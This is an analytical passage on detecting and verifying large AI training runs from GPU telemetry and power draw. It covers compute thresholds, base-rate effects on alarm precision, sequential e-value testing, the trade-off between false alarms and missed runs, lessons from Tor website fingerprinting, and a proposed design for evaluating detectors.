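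One alternative is to classify computation by purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours and type of every workload, such as research, serving customers or monitoring. Answers generated for reinforcement learning would presumably count as research, regardless of how they look in telemetry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a lab divides its computing power. A power meter can't measure purpose, so these schemes depend on honest logs or good audits. Dean and Larsen consider their basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

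### When leading models fall below the line

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he disclosed in it that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

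A perfect detector of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs would therefore not flag most of these models, which would be correct under a rule with that threshold. McCandlish warned that such a threshold could miss capable models if it is the only test, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. He expects Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ threshold to affect his own company more than most, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

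The disclosure also makes errors in size estimates more important. Sacks puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. At that size, a verifier could be off by a factor of two and still know that the model was above 10²⁶. But an estimate of 8×10²⁵ with the same uncertainty could mean anything from 4×10²⁵ to 1.6×10²⁶. Some Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶ and would be easy to classify, but any close to 10²⁶ would be hard to classify from chip-hours or energy.

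A lower threshold would catch more of these models but give the verifier more to monitor. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, and one of 100,000 can do it in under three days. The cutoff for the chip-hour filter would also have to fall tenfold, to about 1.4 million H100-hours. The classifier that labels individual windows might not have to change, since the work on each chip could look the same. Most of the extra difficulty would be in finding smaller clusters and linking their jobs in time to act.

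In the same discussion, backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation, because unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶, and guesses that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about that much even with newer methods. They could both be right about different periods, because if training keeps getting more efficient, fewer of the capable models will exceed any fixed compute threshold each year, and a verifier will have to estimate the size of smaller and smaller runs.

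## How many alarms would be false, and how many training runs missed?

A detector has to pick a training run out from all the other jobs before a verifier can estimate the run's size. Whether the detector's alarms are worth following up depends on its error rates, how rare regulated training is, and how the verifier combines thousands of telemetry windows into one decision.

### Precision when training is rare

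Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here $b\,d$ is the share of all jobs that the detector flags correctly, and $(1-b)f$ is the share it flags wrongly.

Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 jobs, 10 of which are regulated training. Its detector has the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured on their own data, 98.9% detection and 3.06% false alarms. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 training jobs. It also flags about 306 of the other 9,990, so only 3% of its alarms are right. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 10 false alarms and a precision of 50%. (The published rates are per 30-second window. The example uses them as if they were per job, and the real rates per job could be quite different.)

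The table shows precision for other base rates and false-alarm rates, with detection fixed at 98.9%.

| Regulated training jobs per 10,000 | 3.06% false alarms | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 25% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The detection rate affects precision much less. If the detector with 0.1% false alarms caught only half of the ten training jobs, precision would fall from 50% to 33%.

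Security researchers ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network with a million log entries and two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten entries. If the security software catches every trace and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless entries, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Missing some of the traces has a much smaller effect. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of them instead of all of them reduces the share of real alarms from two-thirds to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than missed break-ins do.

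The provider's position could be worse than in the first example, which assumes that none of the other 9,990 jobs is training. If 1,000 of them were small, permitted training runs, the detector would flag about 989 of those too. It would correctly identify them as training, but fewer than 1% of the flagged jobs would be regulated.

The chip-hour filter from the previous section helps with both problems. Suppose it rules out 9,900 jobs as too small and keeps all ten regulated ones. If none of the other 90 remaining jobs is training, the same detector wrongly flags about three of them, and precision rises from 3% to 78%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the biggest jobs on a cloud are likely to include large chatbot services, which are harder to tell from training than most small jobs.

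### From one window to a whole day

The detector of Kimpson and colleagues, which looks for the rhythm of training in a site's power draw, has a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows. If errors in different windows are independent, the chance that a site that is doing no training triggers at least one false alarm in a day is $1 - 0.99^{288}$, or about 94%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A 1% error rate per window could also come entirely from one site in a hundred whose load has a training-like rhythm. That site would be in alarm all day, and the other 99 never would. Based on the published rate alone, the share of innocent sites with an alarm on a given day could be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%.

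The same uncertainty applies to misses. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misses 1.1% of training windows. If the missed windows are scattered across runs, nearly every run would still be detected, since even an hour of training has 120 windows. If they are concentrated in particular runs, about 1% of training would go entirely undetected.

A stricter threshold for each window would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more training. The threshold would also be hard to set. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% per day, the false alarm rate per window would have to be about 0.0035%, or one in 29,000. The verifier would need around 100 days of recordings from an innocent site to expect even one window that extreme.

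### Adding up weak evidence

Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows, so that many mildly suspicious ones can add up to an alarm and a single odd one usually can't. Their test works like this:

1. Simulate 5,000 windows from innocent sites and score each one with the detector.
2. Score a new window from the monitored site. Its p-value is roughly the share of innocent windows that scored at least as high. More exactly, if $m$ of the 5,000 did, then $p = (1+m)/5001$. This way of getting a p-value, by ranking a new score among old ones, is called conformal.
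3. Convert the p-value into an e-value, $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A suspicious window has an e-value above 1 and an unremarkable one has an e-value below 1.
4. Multiply the e-values together as the windows come in.
5. Raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

In this invented example, the alarm comes after 20 minutes:

| Window | Innocent windows scoring at least as high | p-value | e-value | Running product |
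|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2,499 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.001 | 15.8 | 56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0002 | 35.4 | 1,977 |

The formula is chosen to make the product behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. On an innocent site, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars. The verifier can therefore check the product after every window and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 0.1%.

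The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. This rate of 0.15% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%) is consistent with the intended 0.1%. If the verifier had acted on every alarm from a single window, it would have had a false alarm on about 1,890 of those days. Kimpson and colleagues also tried counting the flagged windows at a fixed time, which raised two false alarms in 2,000 days but caught fewer training runs.

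The test can detect obvious training quickly. If two windows both score higher than all 5,000 non-training windows, the product is 1,250, which is high enough to raise the alarm after ten minutes.

The test also catches many runs in which the detector misses most windows. Kimpson and colleagues simulated operators who blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each training step. One version hid 55% of windows from the detector, but the test flagged 68% of these runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. The most effective version hid 73% of windows, and the test still flagged 87% of runs within a day. In small-scale training, this version needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss.

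Longer monitoring wouldn't have caught most of the remaining 13%. In 25 of those 26 runs, the e-values didn't grow on average, because most windows looked too much like those from innocent workloads.

For the same reason, a small but persistent bias can cause a false alarm. Suppose a harmless job makes every window score higher than 80% of the innocent windows used for comparison. No single window would come close to the 1% threshold, but each would have an e-value of 1.12, and after 62 windows, or about five hours, the product would pass 1,000. Kimpson and colleagues' guarantee assumes that false alarms are not correlated, but they warn that at a real site false alarms could be correlated over weeks, for example because of a steady background load.

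Long monitoring can also delay detection. On an innocent site, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window, so after a day it has fallen to around $10^{-24}$. If training then started, the product would take about 90 minutes to reach 1,000 even with perfect evidence, and after a quiet month it would take more than a day and a half. A verifier could limit this delay by resetting the product to 1 every morning, but the 0.1% chance of a false alarm would then apply to each day separately. Across 100 innocent sites, that would mean about 36 false alarms a year. An inspectorate could probably handle that many, but the guarantee is much weaker than a 0.1% chance of ever being wrong about a site.

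### What each kind of mistake costs

A verifier can usually trade misses against false alarms by moving the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms in order to catch every run, and a cloud provider to prefer a higher threshold so that it doesn't flag legitimate customers.

On the 10,000 jobs, a setting with the published rates would produce about 306 false alarms and miss an average of 0.1 training runs. A second setting, with invented rates of 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms, would produce about 10 false alarms and miss an average of one run. The first setting is better only if missing one training run is worse than investigating about 330 false alarms.

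A cloud provider would probably accept more missed training runs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Each false alarm means asking a paying customer to explain what it is doing, perhaps by revealing confidential code. A missed run might lead to a fine, but the provider may never find out that it missed one.

A treaty verifier could reasonably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, because a single missed run might be what the treaty was meant to prevent. But false alarms also do harm. They could lead to false accusations of cheating, or to inspections that expose commercial or military secrets. And if nearly all alarms are false, a government that is cheating can plausibly claim that the next one is false too.

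People also stop reacting to alarms when too many are false. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false. He also mentions old advice that burglars should test an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

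A classifier's probability that a job is training can mislead whoever decides how to handle an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari weighted their data so that training and other work counted equally. If their classifier gives a job a 99% probability of being training, and that figure is accurate for an even mix, the probability is only about 9% where one job in 1,000 is training. A provider would have to correct for the share of its own jobs that are training before showing such numbers.

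**What should follow an alarm?** With a precision of 3%, an alarm justifies at most a closer look. Suppose the verifier has a second check that catches 95% of training and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs. If its errors are independent of the detector's, a job flagged by both has a 38% chance of being regulated training. A third such check raises this to 92%. Each added check also misses 5% of the real cases that reach it, so the detector and the two checks together would catch about 89% of regulated training.

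This works only if the errors are unrelated. If a batch job set off the detector because its power draw has a training-like rhythm, a second power meter would produce the same false alarm. Other kinds of evidence would be more useful. Kimpson and colleagues cite proposals by Shavit (2023) and Baker and colleagues (2025), including chips that log their activity for later analysis, taps on the network between chips, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. A cloud provider has less power to investigate than a treaty body but more records. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep those records, verify what customers report, and in some cases enforce the rules themselves.

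Regulated runs last long enough for the verifier to wait for more evidence. Rahman and Tajdari emphasise that their classifier can raise an alert within 15 seconds, but a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a month on 100,000 GPUs, so waiting a day uses up around 3% of that time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related approach for computer security, which it calls waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless.

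### How many innocent workloads have researchers tested?

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make a detector far more useful, but nobody has tested enough kinds of innocent work to show that a detector achieves it. Suppose a detector makes no errors on $n$ independently chosen innocent workloads. If its true false-alarm rate is $q$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is

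$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 25 workloads, this is 11%. To get it down to 0.1%, the detector would have to classify about 3,000 workloads with no errors, or about 4,700 with one.

The result depends on what counts as a workload. Gargiulo and Kulp's 250 recordings of non-AI work cover only 25 operations, with ten recordings of each. If a detector classifies one recording of a sorting program correctly, it will probably classify the other nine correctly too.

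| Innocent work tested | Number | Highest plausible false-alarm rate if there were no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, non-AI recordings | 250 | 1.2% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, types of non-AI work | 25 | 11% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, models running inference | 17 | 16% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, types of inference and non-AI work | 56–59 | 5% |

These are best cases, because both detectors made errors. The researchers also picked the workloads themselves, so they aren't a random sample. Rahman and Tajdari left out multi-user chatbots and other common kinds of work, such as data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics.

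The 2,000 innocent days in the simulation all come from one model of how inference uses power. They are good evidence that the test behaves as expected mathematically, but for estimating how often real sites would trigger it, they count as closer to one workload than to 2,000.

Choosing a threshold on the test data can also produce a result with no false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp used a backup rule that looks for a brief dip in the current, and they set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings. The absence of added false alarms on those recordings was therefore guaranteed. They recognised this and also tried the rule on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

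Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, raised a similar objection to an evaluation of security software that had found low false-alarm rates. The developers already had access to data very similar to the test data, so the test was weak evidence of how their software would handle unfamiliar but harmless activity.

### What happened with website fingerprinting

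The closest parallel to training detection is research on Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit by encrypting their traffic and passing it through three volunteers' computers. In website fingerprinting, an attacker tries to identify the site from the timing and direction of the encrypted packets, which, like GPU telemetry, reveal the pattern of an activity but not its content. Researchers first tested closed worlds, where users visit only sites on a list, and got very high accuracy. In an open world, users can visit any site, and the attacker tries to recognise a few monitored pages.

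*High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* shows how much precision depends on the base rate. Wang collected 200 visits to each of 100 monitored pages and one visit to each of 80,000 others. The best existing method caught 94% of monitored visits with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Its precision would be 99.5% if monitored and other visits were equally common, but it was 14% with 1,000 other visits for every monitored one.

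Wang then made the classifiers more cautious. In one version, a random forest rejected its first choice unless that choice matched the traffic far better than the three runners-up. It raised no false alarms on the 80,000 other pages, and its precision at 1,000 to 1 rose from 2.4% to at least 86%. The 86% is a lower limit because finding no false alarms on 80,000 pages is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of about one in 21,000. It may still be a little optimistic, since Wang seems to have chosen the settings that worked best on the same data.

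This caution lowers the detection rate. Wang required the classifiers to catch only 20% of monitored visits, arguing that people tend to return to the same pages, so an attacker gets many chances. After 1,000 page visits, his cautious classifier identified 99% of the users for whom one visit in 100 was to a monitored page. It flagged none of the users who never visited a monitored page, whereas the original classifier flagged at least 25% of them. A training run offers even more chances because it has thousands of windows, so a training detector may also do better to flag few windows and almost never be wrong.

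All of Wang's data came from one computer that loaded pages automatically. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) reports that earlier research relied almost entirely on synthetic data like this, and presents the first dataset of genuine Tor traffic to replace it. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) evaluated an attack on real users' traffic. Its accuracy was above 95% for five popular sites, but below 80% for 25 sites and below 60% for 100.

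The latest results are better for the attacker. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) argue in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* that the earlier study handicapped the attack by fitting it at one end of the Tor network and using it at the other. They ran their own relay at the users' end and recorded real traffic there as the negatives, without storing addresses or destinations. The recordings for fitting and testing were a month apart. The positives were visits by their own computers to 103 chosen pages. They fitted the classifiers on visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada.

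The best method detected 92.2% of monitored visits with 95.6% precision when there were ten other visits for every monitored one, a base rate of 9%. That is impressive on real traffic, but a base rate this high still makes high precision easier to reach. The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.3%, which would reduce precision to about 20% if there were 1,000 other visits for every monitored one.

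Two newer methods had the highest F-scores of the five on a standard laboratory dataset, 0.96 and 0.95, but scored only 0.05 and 0.01 on visits from the unfamiliar network. The best method, which uses only the direction of the packets, barely changed. Shadbeh and colleagues attribute the other two methods' drop to their reliance on timing. Both recovered when the fitting data included both networks. Detectors of AI training also rely on timing, so the best detector in one data centre may not be the best in another.

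### A test that would measure the right errors

Nobody appears to have tested a training detector this way yet. A cloud provider could do it by adapting the Tor design:

1. **Choose innocent jobs at random from real customers' work.** Pick customers first and then one job from each, because 3,000 jobs from 50 customers may be little more informative than 50 jobs.
2. **Keep whole types of work, and later months, out of the fitting data.** On the Summit supercomputer, classifiers named known jobs less accurately in later months. A new GPU model should be part of the test as well, at least once per hardware generation.
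3. **Fix the threshold, and the rule for combining windows, before the test begins.**
4. **Count each run once.** A run is either flagged or not, however many windows it has.
5. **Investigate every flagged job** to find out whether it really was training.
6. **Report the errors for each kind of work, with intervals.** Three false alarms in 2,000 runs should appear as 0.05–0.44%, and a low average shouldn't hide a detector that always flags prompt processing.

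Step 5 is necessary because real jobs come without labels. Shadbeh and colleagues had the same problem, since a stranger might visit one of their monitored pages and the visit would be wrongly counted as a false alarm. They reduced the risk by choosing unpopular pages, so that at most about one visit in 10,000 would be to any of them. A provider can't control how common training is, but it can ask the customers whose jobs the detector flagged. With 3,000 jobs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would have to check roughly three false alarms with customers, plus any real training jobs in the sample.

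Easy cases can make a detector look better than it is. Shadbeh and colleagues discarded recordings that were smaller than any monitored page, because every classifier would have rejected them. A provider should similarly leave idle GPUs out of the main score.

Random sampling is a poor way to find missed training runs. If one job in 1,000 is regulated training, even a detector that missed every such job would be wrong about only one in every 1,000 jobs it cleared. The verifier needs to test the detector on runs it already knows are training. To show a detection rate of at least 95%, the detector would have to catch 59 out of 59 independent runs. The verifier can run these itself for small models. For models near the legal thresholds, it would have to rely on runs that developers declare openly, and there may not be 59 of those in a year. Results on declared runs also wouldn't measure how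 well the detector catches hidden ones.

A large cloud provider probably has enough customers to collect 3,000 reasonably independent innocent jobs, but a treaty verifier that monitors 100 data centres cannot collect that many. It could record each site for a year, but a site's days resemble one another, so 36,500 site-days may contain only a few hundred distinct situations. The verifier may never be able to show that its false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%, and would have to plan for more inspections than its test results predict.
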